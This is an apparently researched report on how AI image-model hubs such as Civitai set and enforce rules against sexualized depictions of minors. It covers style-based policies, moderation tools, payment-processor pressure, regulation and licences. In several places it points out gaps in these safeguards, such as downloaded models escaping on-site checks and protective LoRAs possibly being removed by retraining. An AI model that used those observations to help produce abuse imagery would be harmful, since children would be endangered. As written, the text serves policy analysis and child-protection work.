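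Civitai has kept this combination. In 2024 it told Thorn that its terms barred people from using or uploading models to generate CSAM, other sexually exploitative depictions of children, or photorealistic depictions of children. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's progress report for the year to April 2025, describes the terms in nearly the same words.

| | Sexual context | Non-sexual context |
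|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic minor | Banned | Banned |
| Stylized minor | Banned | Allowed |

Civitai's ban on sexual drawings of minors is based on both its 2023 policy and a document it published in April 2024, when it signed Thorn's child safety principles. The document defines AI-generated CSAM as a picture or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor, made with the help of AI. The definition does not require the picture to look real. Another passage describes such material as photorealistic, but only to explain why police struggle to find victims. The document also defines a wider category, child sexual exploitation material, which includes any image that sexualizes a child, so a suggestive drawing can break the rules without being explicit.

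The evidence that Civitai allows innocent drawings of children is indirect. The company told Portnoff and Simpson that it struggled to write consistent guidelines for anime-styled children, particularly for telling innocent pictures from potentially exploitative ones, which it would not need to do if it banned all such pictures.

These rules apply to pictures that users post, models they upload and images they generate on the site. Whether a picture breaks the rules depends on what it shows, but the terms forbid uploading a model *for* generating banned material, which seems to depend on the model's purpose. Civitai has not applied this consistently. It told Thorn that it had removed 282 models after discovering that they were "capable of producing" AI-generated CSAM or other exploitative material. Most popular anime models would probably fail a test of capability alone, so Civitai presumably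 acts on capability only when someone gives it evidence about a particular model.

### Four hard cases

The 34-year-old railway engineer looks like an adult in the main story of her comic and like a small child in its humorous strips. Civitai allows non-sexual drawings of her in either style, regardless of her age. A moderator would probably remove a photorealistic version with a child's face and proportions, even if it isn't sexual. A sexual drawing in the style of the strips is harder to judge because it breaks the rules only if she counts as a minor.

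Neither of Thorn's reports describes a Civitai rule for choosing between a character's stated age and her appearance. Other sites do have such rules. JanitorAI, a site for chatbot characters, bans a category of content defined by childlike appearance "regardless of stated age" and closes the accounts of people who post it. Under that wording, the engineer's official age would not help the uploader. Civitai's senior moderators discuss edge cases to keep decisions consistent, which lets them consider context but leaves artists unable to predict the result.

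The reverse problem arises when a fan draws an underage character as an adult. Suppose the comic has a 15-year-old apprentice, and someone draws her at 30, running the railway. A sexual version of this picture shows an adult if the rule goes by appearance, but a minor if it goes by official age. The answer may reasonably differ for a LoRA of the same character. A LoRA trained on the original comic will normally draw her at 15, whatever its uploader intends, so her official age is a good guide to what the file produces, but a much poorer guide to a single picture in which she has grey hair.

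Semi-realistic styles combine, for example, photographic skin and lighting with large anime eyes. Civitai bans sexual pictures of minors in both photorealistic and stylized form, so whether a semi-realistic picture counts as photorealistic matters only if the picture is innocent. A moderator who misjudges the style of an innocent picture will either remove a harmless portrait or leave one up, so a vague boundary is fairly safe here. The boundary matters more for models, because even if a semi-realistic LoRA of a child is innocent in itself, people can combine it with a model that has learned sexual content.

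A general anime model can draw all of these characters in many styles. It passes the purpose test because its developer did not make it for a banned purpose, provided that its description and sample pictures follow the rules. Civitai can still apply its rules to pictures people make with the model on its site, but not to pictures they make with it on their own computers.

### How other platforms word the rule

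Hugging Face does not distinguish between styles. Gorwa and Veale record that in August 2023 its policy restricted "All sexual content involving minors". *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) quotes the 2025 version, which prohibits "underage nudity or any sexual content involving minors". Neither phrase mentions fictional characters, so one could argue that a "minor" must be a real person, though "any sexual content" suggests a broad reading. Unlike Civitai's rules, this wording doesn't ban non-sexual photorealistic images of children. Such a ban would suit Hugging Face badly because it hosts models for many kinds of research, and some of those models need ordinary photographs of families.

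Hugging Face is clearer about how it judges a model. Since July 2023, its staff have considered where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. This lets them act on evidence from outside the model file, such as a forum post explaining what a vaguely described model is for.

Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing art, told the BBC in June 2023 that it had banned all photorealistic sexual depictions of minors on May 31. The ban did not cover drawings. Patreon, an American service through which fans pay artists, told the BBC that creators could not raise money for work devoted to sexual themes involving minors, and its statement made no exception for drawings.

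Reddit's 2018 rule against sexualizing minors explicitly covers fantasy content, including anime (Loveridge, 2018, *Reddit's New Pornography Rules Includes Ban of 'Fantasy' Minor Content*). It can also apply to pictures of fully clothed minors. Drawing style is therefore no defence, but the rule doesn't define when an ordinary picture of a clothed teenager becomes sexual.

All these rules were easier to write for pictures than for models. GitHub, a software-sharing site that hosts some image-making programs, had guidelines in 2019 that banned "content that may involve the exploitation or sexualization of minors". Gorwa and Veale note that it was hard under this policy to distinguish between content, content stored inside a model, and a model's potential to generate content. By 2023 GitHub did not tolerate content "associated with" sexual exploitation or abuse. That wording could cover a model,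 but GitHub doesn't explain how close the association must be.

### Why treat photorealism more strictly?

The case for banning sexual photorealistic images of minors is straightforward, but a ban on non-sexual ones needs more explanation because parents post real photographs of their children online every day.

The best reason to exclude models that specialise in realistic children is that image models can combine what they have learned. Civitai already hosts models that draw adults in sexual scenes. If it also hosted models of realistic children, it would supply both abilities needed to make realistic abuse images. Thorn recommends separating children from adult sexual content in training data, and Civitai's exclusion applies something like that rule to a whole website. Civitai does not keep the two apart for drawings, since it hosts both innocent anime children and sexual anime models.

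General realistic models can already depict children, but a specialised LoRA makes the result more reliable and requires less skill, so refusing to host one still has some effect. That refusal takes little away from Civitai's users, while refusing every drawn child would exclude a large share of anime characters.

The reason Thorn and Civitai emphasise most is that realistic AI images take up investigators' time. Police already search through huge numbers of images for children in danger, and realistic AI images add to that number. Someone then has to establish whether each child exists. Drawings do not normally prompt a search for a victim, but they still take some time to process. Google told Portnoff and Simpson that in 2024 it sent hundreds of thousands of computer-generated and drawn items to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports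 in the United States. Recognising a cartoon is much quicker than tracing a child, so the argument still favours treating realistic images as more urgent. However, it supports only the ban on sexual images, because nobody reports an innocent picture to the police.

Realistic pictures can also copy real children. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes models on Hugging Face designed to make sexual images of celebrities, some of whom were minors when the source pictures were taken. Drawings can have a recognisable likeness too, so this is a reason to ban likenesses in every style. Civitai did roughly this in May 2025, when it banned models of real people, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports. That ban makes likeness a weaker reason for a rule specifically about realism.

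American law gives a hub another reason to be cautious about photorealistic images, because the hub must report realistic sexual images of children to NCMEC but not obscene drawings. If it bans every photorealistic minor, its moderators can remove a doubtful picture without first deciding whether it is sexual, though they still have to decide whether to report it. English law gives less support for treating drawings differently, since it also criminalises certain sexual drawings of children. But that is an argument for banning those drawings, as Civitai does, not innocent ones.

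### Objections from both directions

Some child protection advocates think rules based on realism are too lenient towards drawings. In its 2019 guidelines, the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child expressed deep concern about sexual drawings and virtual images of children who do not exist. It encouraged governments to ban them, especially where people use them to exploit children. One fear is that sexual drawings make abuse seem acceptable to the people who look at them.

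There is little evidence for that effect. A Danish clinic that advised its government in 2012 found no evidence that fictional images alone lead people to abuse children. This doesn't prove the images are harmless, especially as researchers can't ethically test the question by experiment. Harm by another route is easier to establish, because an abuser can show a child a cartoon to make abuse seem normal. A rule based on image style doesn't prevent this, since a cartoon may work as well as a photograph.

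Civitai already bans sexual drawings of minors, so the normalization argument matters most there in ambiguous cases. If someone posts a suggestive picture of a character who could be 16 or 26, a moderator worried about normalization would remove it, while one worried only about real victims would probably leave it.

Defenders of artistic freedom argue that a drawing has no victim, that nobody can prove the age of an invented character, and that broad rules deter artists from serious work about adolescence or abuse. By this reasoning, it is sensible to draw the line at realism because the risk to actual children depends on it, and Civitai's ban on sexual drawings of minors goes too far. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, an American nonprofit, assisted the defence in *United States v. Handley*, the Iowa prosecution over manga. In Japan, the manga artist Ken Akamatsu campaigned against extending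 the child pornography law to drawings and won a seat in parliament in 2022.

Civitai can answer that it is a private company whose rules carry no criminal penalties, and that artists can publish rejected work elsewhere. This answer becomes weaker if most large sites adopt the same rule, particularly if they do so because the same few payment companies insist on it. But the objection is also weaker against a model hub than against a publisher, because someone who uploads a LoRA for making unlimited sexual pictures of a young character can't defend it by showing why it matters to a story, as a novelist or manga artist can defend a scene.

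Both sides can complain that the line between photorealistic and stylized images is unclear. Some makers of Pony-based models have retrained a cartoon model towards realism in steps, with no single step at which drawings become photographs. Civitai could deal with this by treating every doubtful style as photorealistic. It would lose some innocent semi-realistic portraits of children, but that is a modest loss for a site that mainly serves adults who want to draw other things.

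### Checks in on-site generation

In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported on leaked documents from OctoML, whose computers ran Civitai's image generator. OctoML's staff had concluded that some pictures users made could count as child pornography. The same day, Civitai added two protections to the generator, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. One blocked requests that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. The other was an embedding, a small file that changes how a model responds, which Civitai designed to stop the generator from drawing minors in sexual contexts.

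The generator also briefly stopped producing any sexual images. Civitai told unhappy users that a new computing supplier might restore the feature within a day. This suggests that a supplier could change what the site allowed faster than the site's written policy had.

Unlike a word filter, the embedding acted on the model, so it did not depend on recognising a forbidden phrase. Civitai later developed the idea into what it calls semi-permeable membranes, which are LoRAs that load alongside a model and suppress chosen combinations of content. They are based on a published method for erasing concepts from image models. Civitai trains several on different concepts and merges them. This is close to what an anime hub needs to block sexual content involving young characters while still allowing young characters and adult sexual content separately. Civitai has not published a failure rate for the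 method.

By mid-2024 the company also screened prompts with word lists and a classifier, a program trained to sort text or pictures into categories. The classifier checked the latest prompt along with the user's earlier ones, which can reveal an intention that isn't clear from any single prompt. Staff reviewed whatever the system flagged. When the system detected a possible attempt to make CSAM, it showed the user a warning, and repeated attempts led to suspension. But Civitai did not comprehensively check the finished pictures, a gap that Thorn identified in its first report.

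*From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai's history of these checks, calls the word patterns in use at the start of that year "clever but brittle". The patterns covered 18,000 concepts and variations. Whenever users found a gap, an engineer had to write, review and release a fix, which took days.

In March 2025 Civitai began checking generated pictures with a vision-language model, an AI system that can interpret an image and apply written instructions to it. The model can detect that a character looks like a child even when the prompt gives an adult age. Software from Moonbounce now lets staff write a rule, test it on hundreds of pictures and put it into use within hours.

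Hundreds of test pictures are enough to expose a badly worded rule but too few to measure rare mistakes. If testing a rule on 300 randomly chosen pictures turns up no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 mistakes per million pictures, and Civitai's users make millions. A test set of mostly difficult cases would find more problems but would not measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

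Two months later the company introduced a moderation game called Knights of New Order, in which users rate how mature a picture is. They now submit millions of ratings a month. Like the content ratings on boorus, these measure how sexual a picture is, not how old anyone in it looks. Reliable ratings can still help with drawn minors, because once a moderator has decided that a character is a child, whether the picture is allowed depends on whether it is sexual. However, volunteers who enjoy anime may disagree with a parent or a police officer about what looks suggestive.

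*From Regex to Real-Time* concludes that correcting a rule quickly matters more than getting it right the first time. That is reasonable for on-site generation, where a corrected filter applies to every user's next request. It is a poor principle for downloads, because if Civitai removes a harmful model after three days, everyone who already downloaded it still has it.

### Checks on a downloadable file

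When someone uploads a model, Civitai's software checks its name, tags, other descriptive information and sample pictures for signs of minors. Some of these checks use commercial tools from Hive, a moderation company, including one that estimates characteristics such as age from images. These tools can find a LoRA whose page openly presents a child character, but they do not test what the model can draw, so they reveal little about a model with a bland description and pictures of landscapes.

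| Material | What Civitai reported checking by 2025 | What remained unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| On-site generation | Prompt, earlier prompts and finished picture | Whatever the classifiers and reviewers missed |
| Uploaded picture | The picture, and whether it matches one already removed | The maker's other pictures |
| LoRA trained on the site | The training pictures and their descriptions | How people use the LoRA after downloading it |
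| Uploaded model | Description, tags, file names and sample pictures | What else the model can draw |

Civitai usually doesn't know what data a model was trained on, except for LoRAs that users train on its own computers. The company says it checks every set of training pictures for these LoRAs, rejects any with photorealistic minors, and looks again at any set that includes minors to see whether it also contains adult sexual content. This is close to the separation rule that Creţu and colleagues tested, but applied to sets small enough for people to inspect. The check for adult sexual content also covers drawings, because it applies to any depiction of minors. LoRAs trained elsewhere and uploaded as finished files don't go through these checks, because Civitai never sees the training pictures.

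When staff confirm that a model breaks the rules, Civitai records a digital fingerprint of the file and blocks new uploads of it. In 2024 Thorn noted that the company did not search its existing collection for other copies. By 2025 Civitai was running that search daily. Fingerprints work well for recognising known files but can't help moderators assess new ones.

Civitai therefore relies heavily on users to find violations. A person who reports a model must supply evidence that it produced the offending picture. This requirement protects uploaders from malicious complaints, but someone who only suspects a model has to find such a picture or make one, and making one may be a crime. Civitai could do more of this work itself by accepting reports based on suspicious descriptions or training pictures.

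Civitai could improve its checks by running each new model on a fixed set of prompts and classifying the resulting images. It told Thorn in 2024 that it hoped to have a trial version of this later that year, and a year later it again expected one "later this year". It said it lacked the hardware to test every upload. Laws against producing illegal images would also limit which prompts it could use, though it could test separately for young characters and sexual content. Many ordinary anime models can generate each of these, so the results would be most useful for deciding which models a person should review.

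Thorn also wants Civitai to add its semi-permeable membranes to downloadable models or remove those models, starting with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its descendants. Thorn is particularly concerned about version 1.5 because its training data included CSAM. By 2025, Civitai had added the protection to one series of models and was testing it on others. The protection may discourage casual misuse after download, but a user may be able to undo it by training the model further, and Thorn's report gives no evidence that it survives such training.

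A more dependable option is to offer some models only for on-site generation, so users never receive the file. Civitai already does this for certain models. It works only while no other site offers the file, so it suits new models better than old ones.

### The figures Civitai gave Thorn

For Thorn's first report, Civitai could say only that it had sent 72 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2024, without separating generated images from uploaded ones. Portnoff and Simpson's report has many more figures, all counted from April 2024, when Civitai joined the initiative.

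| What Civitai counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Prompts seeking to sexualize children | 338,292 |
| Warnings shown to users | 1,691,460 |
| AI-generated CSAM found in on-site results | 191 |
| User reports about models | 13,156 |
| Models removed because they could produce such material | 282 |
| Accounts banned | 21,842 |

The number of warnings is exactly five times the number of prompts. Civitai explained that warnings appear earlier, before it has established what a user intends, which accounts for the higher number but not the exact ratio. One figure was probably calculated from the other, or the system counts a violation after a fixed number of warnings, so the two are not independent measurements.

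The gap between 338,292 prompts and 191 confirmed results could mean that the prompt filter stops nearly everything, that the check on finished pictures misses a lot, or that reviewers apply a narrower definition to pictures than the filter applies to prompts. Civitai did not separate anime from photorealistic images in these figures, so they don't show how well it handles drawn minors.

Civitai said in both 2024 and 2025 that its own image detectors were 75% to 80% accurate. Suppose one picture in a thousand breaks the rules, and a detector correctly classifies 80% of violating pictures and 80% of permitted ones. In a million pictures, it would catch 800 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flag almost 200,000 other pictures, about 250 for every violation caught. Civitai says people review every flagged picture, so it presumably sets its detectors to raise far fewer false alarms, which usually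 means missing more violations.

The 282 removed models are about 0.1% of the roughly 232,000 files that Wagner and Cetinic counted on the site up to January 2025. Fifteen of the 282 returned with protections added. There was one removal for every 47 user reports about models, although many reports may have been duplicates or mistaken. Without testing a random sample of files, nobody can tell what share of the rule-breaking models was removed.

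Thorn collected the figures through a survey and some interviews, and warns that it has not confirmed them. By November 2025 it was also Civitai's partner in detecting CSAM, which is another reason to want an independent assessment. The reports are still useful because they list what each company has failed to do, and Civitai had little to gain by admitting that it did not test new models.

Outside researchers have only partly checked how well Civitai enforces its rules. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found no models on Civitai designed to produce photorealistic minors and judged that the ban seemed well enforced. But the study was about deepfakes, and a search of public listings can miss a model whose page conceals its purpose. *Video Deepfake Abuse* searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. Several of those terms are ordinary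 words, so an unknown number of the results are innocent models.

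## Payment processors, regulators and licences in 2025

Civitai changed its rules several times in 2025, mostly because of payment processors, the companies that connect a website to banks and to card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Processors can turn away any business they consider too risky, and Civitai needs them to sell memberships and Buzz, the site's currency, which users spend on making images. New laws and a revised policy from Stability AI led to further changes. Few of these changes were aimed at characters who look young.

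### The April bans

In January, months before Civitai changed anything, payment processors told it to remove all sexual content, not just moderate it better, or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai (2025) told users about this ultimatum in an October announcement, *Civitai Green Gets an Upgrade*.

Civitai tried to compromise. In April it banned content showing incest, self-harm, and fetishes involving bodily excretions or diapers, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also banned pictures of guns pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Models of real people could stay, but they no longer earned money and became harder to find. In its announcement, Civitai cited scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public. In *From Regex to Real-Time*, it says more directly that it added the April categories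 to meet payment processors' needs.

None of these categories depends on age. Civitai had banned sexual pictures of minors, drawn or photorealistic, since 2023, so the April rules added nothing where moderators already recognised a character as a child. Two of the April bans may help in doubtful cases, because moderators can apply them without deciding how old a character is. The diaper ban covers a fetish that often presents adults as small children, and the incest ban covers pictures that present one character as another's son or daughter. This benefit seems to be a side effect, since Civitai grouped diapers with bodily excretions. The bans on self-harm, guns and hypnosis have no particular connection with young-looking characters.

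### Losing card payments

The compromise failed within a month. On May 20, Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) warned users that the processor would stop serving the site that Friday, but the processor stopped a day early without notice. Users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* also reported. Civitai hurried to offer cryptocurrency and direct bank transfers. It expected card payments to return in June, but they returned in October and only for part of the business.

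The April bans had not saved card payments, so some users asked Civitai to reverse them. Civitai refused because processors that specialise in riskier businesses would not begin talks without the bans.

Civitai did not name the processor that left, so the processor's exact reasons are unclear. Civitai blamed a general policy of treating AI sites with sexual content as high risk, and told users that nothing they had done caused the departure. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* instead attributes the decision to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Neither account mentions drawn minors.

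Card-network rules may have contributed, although Civitai did not cite any. Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks to ensure that adult sites document the age and consent of everyone shown. A site can do this for filmed performers by collecting identity documents, but generated people and drawn characters have none.

Civitai reported that the number of people buying Buzz fell 53% after it lost card payments, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Tensor.Art, a rival hub, also came under pressure from payment processors and "temporarily" restricted models and posts involving pornography or celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Uploaders who disliked Civitai's new rules therefore could not count on finding looser ones at another large hub.

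### Cards return, without sexual content

In August 2025 Civitai launched Civitai Green, a view of the site that filtered out sexual content. In October it turned Green into a separate site with its own currency, which people could buy by card through Stripe, a large payment processor. The main site kept its sexual content and still could not take cards.

From October, Civitai also let users spend Blue Buzz, the free currency they earn by taking part in the site, only on non-sexual images. Sexual images required Yellow Buzz, which users buy or receive from others as tips or as payment for the use of their models.

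Charging for every request probably did more to curb sexualized content depicting minors than the April bans did. Civitai said it made the change partly because people testing harmful requests against its filters relied on free resources. Repeated attempts now cost money, but Civitai has not published figures showing whether they became rarer.

Users could still spend Blue Buzz, the free currency, on training LoRAs, because Civitai classed training as "SFW infrastructure work" (safe for work). Someone could therefore train a LoRA for sexual pictures without paying Civitai, then download it and make the pictures at home. A year later, the company had narrowed this gap. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's weekly updates, people without a membership may have to pay in Yellow Buzz if their training pictures include mature ones.

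Civitai has given two explanations for the return of card payments. Its October announcement said that processors wanted sexual content gone, however good the moderation was, and Stripe's payments arrived on Green, the site that excluded such content. In November 2025, *From Regex to Real-Time* instead credited the company's moderation with showing payment companies how much control it had. Good moderation may well have convinced Stripe that Green would stay free of sexual content, but it did not bring cards back to the site that allowed it. A hub that hosts adult content therefore gains little with payment companies by getting better at recognising drawn minors.

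### One catalogue on two sites

In April 2026 Civitai made civitai.com a safe-for-work site and moved mature content, including sexual content, to civitai.red. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* attributes the change largely to mainstream payment processors. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* describes payments on civitai.red as crypto-only, although Sogni competes with Civitai and wrote the page to attract Civitai's users.

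The split separates pages and pictures more than models. According to Releasebot, uploaders have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover on each site since November 2026, and Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content. The model's files and download count are the same on both sites, so the page for a general anime model could show railway stations on one and explicit scenes on the other.

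Moderators on the safe-for-work site, civitai.com, don't have to judge a character's age when they find a sexual picture, because it breaks the rules at any age. On civitai.red, they may have to. The 34-year-old railway engineer looks like a small child in the humorous strips of her comic, so a moderator who finds a sexual picture in that style has to decide whether she counts as a minor. Moderators on civitai.com still have to decide which pictures are sexual, but that is usually easier than deciding an anime character's age.

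Civitai also rewrote its rules on minors in October 2026, replacing a broad line in the civitai.com terms about "dangerous, harmful or inappropriate situations" with two narrower bans, one on sexual content involving minors "in any style" and one on violence against minors. The violence ban also applies on civitai.red. It covers violent settings that only imply harm to a minor, but not ordinary play or small accidents. Many anime series are about teenagers who fight, so if read strictly, the violence ban could remove more drawings of young characters than the sexual content ban does.

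In September 2026, civitai.red also dropped its rule against sexual content involving mind-altered states, one of the categories restricted in April 2025. It kept its bans on non-consent and on drugs in sexual content. Civitai gave no reason for the change. If Sogni is right about crypto-only payments, the site had less need to follow the card companies' preferences.

In October, Civitai stopped checking the captions on LoRA training pictures, except for the trigger word, which users type to activate the LoRA. Captions can show that the person training a LoRA regards a drawn character as a child, even when the picture doesn't make this clear.

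### The ban on real people

On May 22, 2025, the day card payments ended, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, however innocent. The ban covered fan art of film characters who look like the actors playing them, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Civitai cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act.

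Neither law required such a broad ban. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. It gave platforms a year to set up a process for victims to request removal, after which they must act on valid requests within 48 hours. It does not prohibit innocent portraits or models that can generate them. As it stood in May 2025, the AI Act's main rule on deepfakes required people to label them.

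Civitai's notice also cites a more immediate cause, a deadline from specialist payment partners. The company had to remove the material that same week to continue talks with them. The new laws may explain why those partners cared about likenesses.

The ban protects real children, including child actors, from having their faces copied into sexual images, but it doesn't cover invented characters. If a studio filmed the railway engineer's story, the ban would apply to a LoRA that reproduced the actor's face but not to one trained on the original comic, even if it drew the engineer with a child's proportions. The Take It Down Act's rules on AI images don't cover the comic version either, because no identifiable person appears in it.

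Enforcement was quick but incomplete. Five days after the announcement, 404 Media reported that people trying to archive the models had found many of them already gone. It also doubted that software could recognise private individuals, who, unlike film stars, are not in any database of famous faces. In February 2026, Biometric Update cited MIT Technology Review's finding that requests for deepfakes and users' responses to them were still available on the site.

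### Leaving the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services that people in the UK can use, wherever the company is based. Ofcom, the regulator, told all platforms that host pornography to introduce "highly effective" age checks by July 25, 2025 (Antoniou, 2025, *Implementation of age verification requirements under the Online Safety Act 2023*). Civitai responded by blocking British visitors as the deadline arrived.

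*Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, a post by Shakes Fist on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the company's announcement in full. Civitai objected to age checks, two formal risk assessments, ongoing paperwork, and wider moderation under Britain's law on extreme pornography. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and managers can face criminal liability. The company had already met the Home Office several times to defend AI-generated content, so it did not expect to escape regulators' attention.

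Parts of the announcement overstate the burden. Civitai described the age checks as biometric, but Ofcom also accepts other methods. These include credit card checks, which would have been awkward for a site that had just lost its card processor. Civitai also cited a £1.05 million fine against OnlyFans as evidence that Ofcom was already enforcing the Act, but Ofcom imposed that fine under older rules for video-sharing sites.

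Civitai did not mention drawn minors in its announcement. The Act's duties on illegal content do extend to them, because English law bans certain sexual drawings of children, but Civitai complained about the cost of compliance as a whole. Its response cut off all British visitors from the on-site generator, whatever they wanted to draw, though they kept any models they had already downloaded.

The block may also reduce the company's legal risk under Britain's new offence of supplying an illegal image generator, since it is harder to accuse a hub of supplying files in England if it turns away British visitors. Civitai said it might return if the rules changed. Releasebot's copies of its weekly updates from mid-August to November 20, 2026 contain no mention of reopening.

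### Stability AI changes its terms

From July 31, 2025, the acceptable use policy of Stability AI, a model developer, banned people from making sexually explicit content with the company's models. The policy also prohibits CSAM and sexualized depictions of people under 18, according to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. For the models it covers, the ban on explicit content applies whatever the character's age, like the safe-for-work rule on civitai.com.

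Stability AI's policy change covered very little of what Civitai hosted. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) says the site had to remove fewer than 6,000 mature images. Civitai also withdrew 563 LoRAs, merges and other derivatives from its generator but kept them all available for download. People had seldom used these files, which amounted to about a quarter of one percent of the number Wagner and Cetinic had counted on the site.

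Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and models derived from SDXL were unaffected, so Civitai still allowed sexual images made with the most popular anime models.

| Model | Built on | Covered by the 2025 ban |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stability AI's own newer design | Yes |
| SDXL Turbo | SDXL | Yes |
| Pony V6, Illustrious, NoobAI | SDXL | No |
| Pony V7 | AuraFlow | No |
| Anima | An NVIDIA model | No |

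Civitai does not explain the exemption, but the reason lies in the licences. SDXL's licence, like the original Stable Diffusion's, is irrevocable for anyone who respects its list of forbidden uses, which does not include adult sexual content. The licence for Stability AI's newer models requires users to follow the acceptable use policy, a separate document that the company can revise.

The licence matters here, not whether a model derives from SDXL. SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, is as closely related to it as Pony V6 is, but Stability AI made Turbo and could release it on different terms. Pony and Illustrious were built from SDXL under its original licence, and Stability AI could not add a condition later.

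A developer can therefore tighten the rules after release only if the original licence reserved that power. Even then, the change mainly affects services that the developer can find. Civitai could remove Stable Diffusion 3.5 from its generator in a day, but copies on home computers kept working.

Hubs also make mistakes when they apply licences. According to Releasebot, Civitai's generator ran some models until August 2026 even though their makers had refused permission. Some pages showed a button to run the model on Civitai beside a licence line that prohibited it. By October, the company was putting an "SFW only" badge on base models in civitai.red's generator if their licences exclude mature content.

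### Who should decide?

Civitai's main objection to the payment companies was that they punished lawful material. The First Amendment would make it very hard for the United States government to ban all sexual drawings of adults, but a payment processor can demand their removal without publishing a standard or hearing an appeal. 404 Media describes processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what is easily available online. In response to similar pressure on video games, a commenter on the same Slashdot page as the British announcement asked when the payment companies would move on to books, films and music.

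Websites have few alternatives when a payment processor refuses them. Two card networks dominate payments in much of the world, and Civitai spent months approaching processors without finding one that would accept its main site. Processors can argue that, as private businesses, they don't owe anyone their services, but the lack of alternatives makes that argument less convincing.

The processors' better argument is that they may be held responsible for what they help sell. In 2022 a federal judge in California allowed a woman to pursue a claim against Visa over Pornhub videos that showed her being abused as a child. A company facing that risk has reason to avoid a site where it can't easily tell which images are lawful.

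404 Media had reported since 2023 that people were combining models from Civitai at home to make the sexual images of real people that the site's rules forbade. Civitai still defended hosting likenesses until its payment talks depended on removing them, and then it removed them within days. Under the same pressure, it also removed drawings of hypnosis in which no real person appears, so the pressure was effective but not well targeted.

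The argument over the Online Safety Act is partly about the burden on small companies. Civitai called itself a small team and estimated that compliance would take hundreds of hours and tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. A petition questioning the Act gained more than 17,000 signatures. But Civitai sells image generation to thousands of people a month and has backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, so it could probably afford those fees. The continuing costs of age checks and extra moderators, which it did not estimate, are a stronger objection. In the Privacy Guides forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, one participant was unsurprised that a site known for non-consensual pornography had trouble with the Act, while another considered the two unrelated.

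In October 2025, Civitai responded to the payment processors by announcing plans for software that would let thousands of communities run their own versions of the site under their own rules, so that no payment company or government could shut them all down. This would largely meet the objection about lawful speech. But a model that one community rejected for sexualizing young characters could stay available from another, and no company could remove it from both.

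## What survives when a hub removes a model

Models already spread between hubs owned by separate companies, even without the software Civitai has planned. When one hub deletes a file, copies may remain on other hubs, with companies that run models for paying customers, and on the computers of people who downloaded it. Wang and colleagues were the first to measure this across several hubs, using data from eight hubs from October 2022 to May 2026.

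### Searching for advertised uses

Wang and colleagues read the policies of seven hubs and counted a use as harmful if at least one hub prohibited or restricted it. This gave them 17 types of harmful use, including sexual content with minors, likenesses of real people, copyright infringement and spam. The eighth site, which publishes no policy, is an archive that lists models from other hubs and links to files stored elsewhere.

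The researchers searched the hubs for 99 terms taken from the policies and found 42,906 complete models and LoRAs. They then had the language model GPT-5 examine each page's title, tags, description and sample images. GPT-5 identified 28,948 of the files as text-to-image and checked which of the 17 uses each of their pages advertised. It gave 23,947 of them at least one label.

Two experts checked this step by labelling a random 500 of the 28,948 by hand. GPT-5's accuracy was 90%. About one in eight of the labels it applied was wrong (88% precision), and it missed about 6% of the labels the experts applied. These rates don't cover models the search never found, such as those whose pages hide their purpose, so Wang and colleagues regard their total as a minimum.

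The total of 23,947 entries overstates the number of distinct models because the researchers counted every version of a model separately, as well as every copy on another hub. All 8,318 entries from the archive are copies of models that first appeared elsewhere.

Much of the total does not involve minors. About three-quarters of the entries advertise sexual content, 38% advertise copyright infringement, and many advertise both. The most common label, on 17,499 entries, covers sexualized poses, camera angles or props. Neither Civitai nor Hugging Face restricts such content, according to the study's coding, so many of the "harmful" models on those two hubs are probably lawful adult material that the hubs allow.

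Just over half of the entries are built on two anime and cartoon base models, Illustrious (33%) and Pony (20%). The first generations of Stable Diffusion account for another 20%. These shares don't show that Illustrious or Pony lends itself to prohibited uses more than other base models do, because both are very popular and the study doesn't include a comparable count of harmless models. Wang and colleagues give the shares only for all 17 uses combined, not for the minors category.

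### What the minors label establishes

GPT-5 classified 1,105 entries, or 4.6% of the total, as "minors in sexual contexts". The label means that a page appeared to advertise such content, not that anyone tested the model.

The 88% precision figure may not hold for the minors label. It covers all the labels together, and a random sample of 500 models would contain only about 19 with the minors label, too few to measure an error rate reliably. GPT-5 also sometimes misread warnings against a use as offers of it, and in one case classified a model under political misinformation because the model's page discouraged that use. It could make the same mistake with a page that tells users not to depict minors.

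The label also depends on the age GPT-5 assigned to a drawn character. Suppose a LoRA's page shows the 34-year-old railway engineer in a suggestive pose, drawn with a small child's proportions as in her comic's humorous strips. GPT-5 might use her official age or her appearance, and the category's name doesn't specify which is correct.

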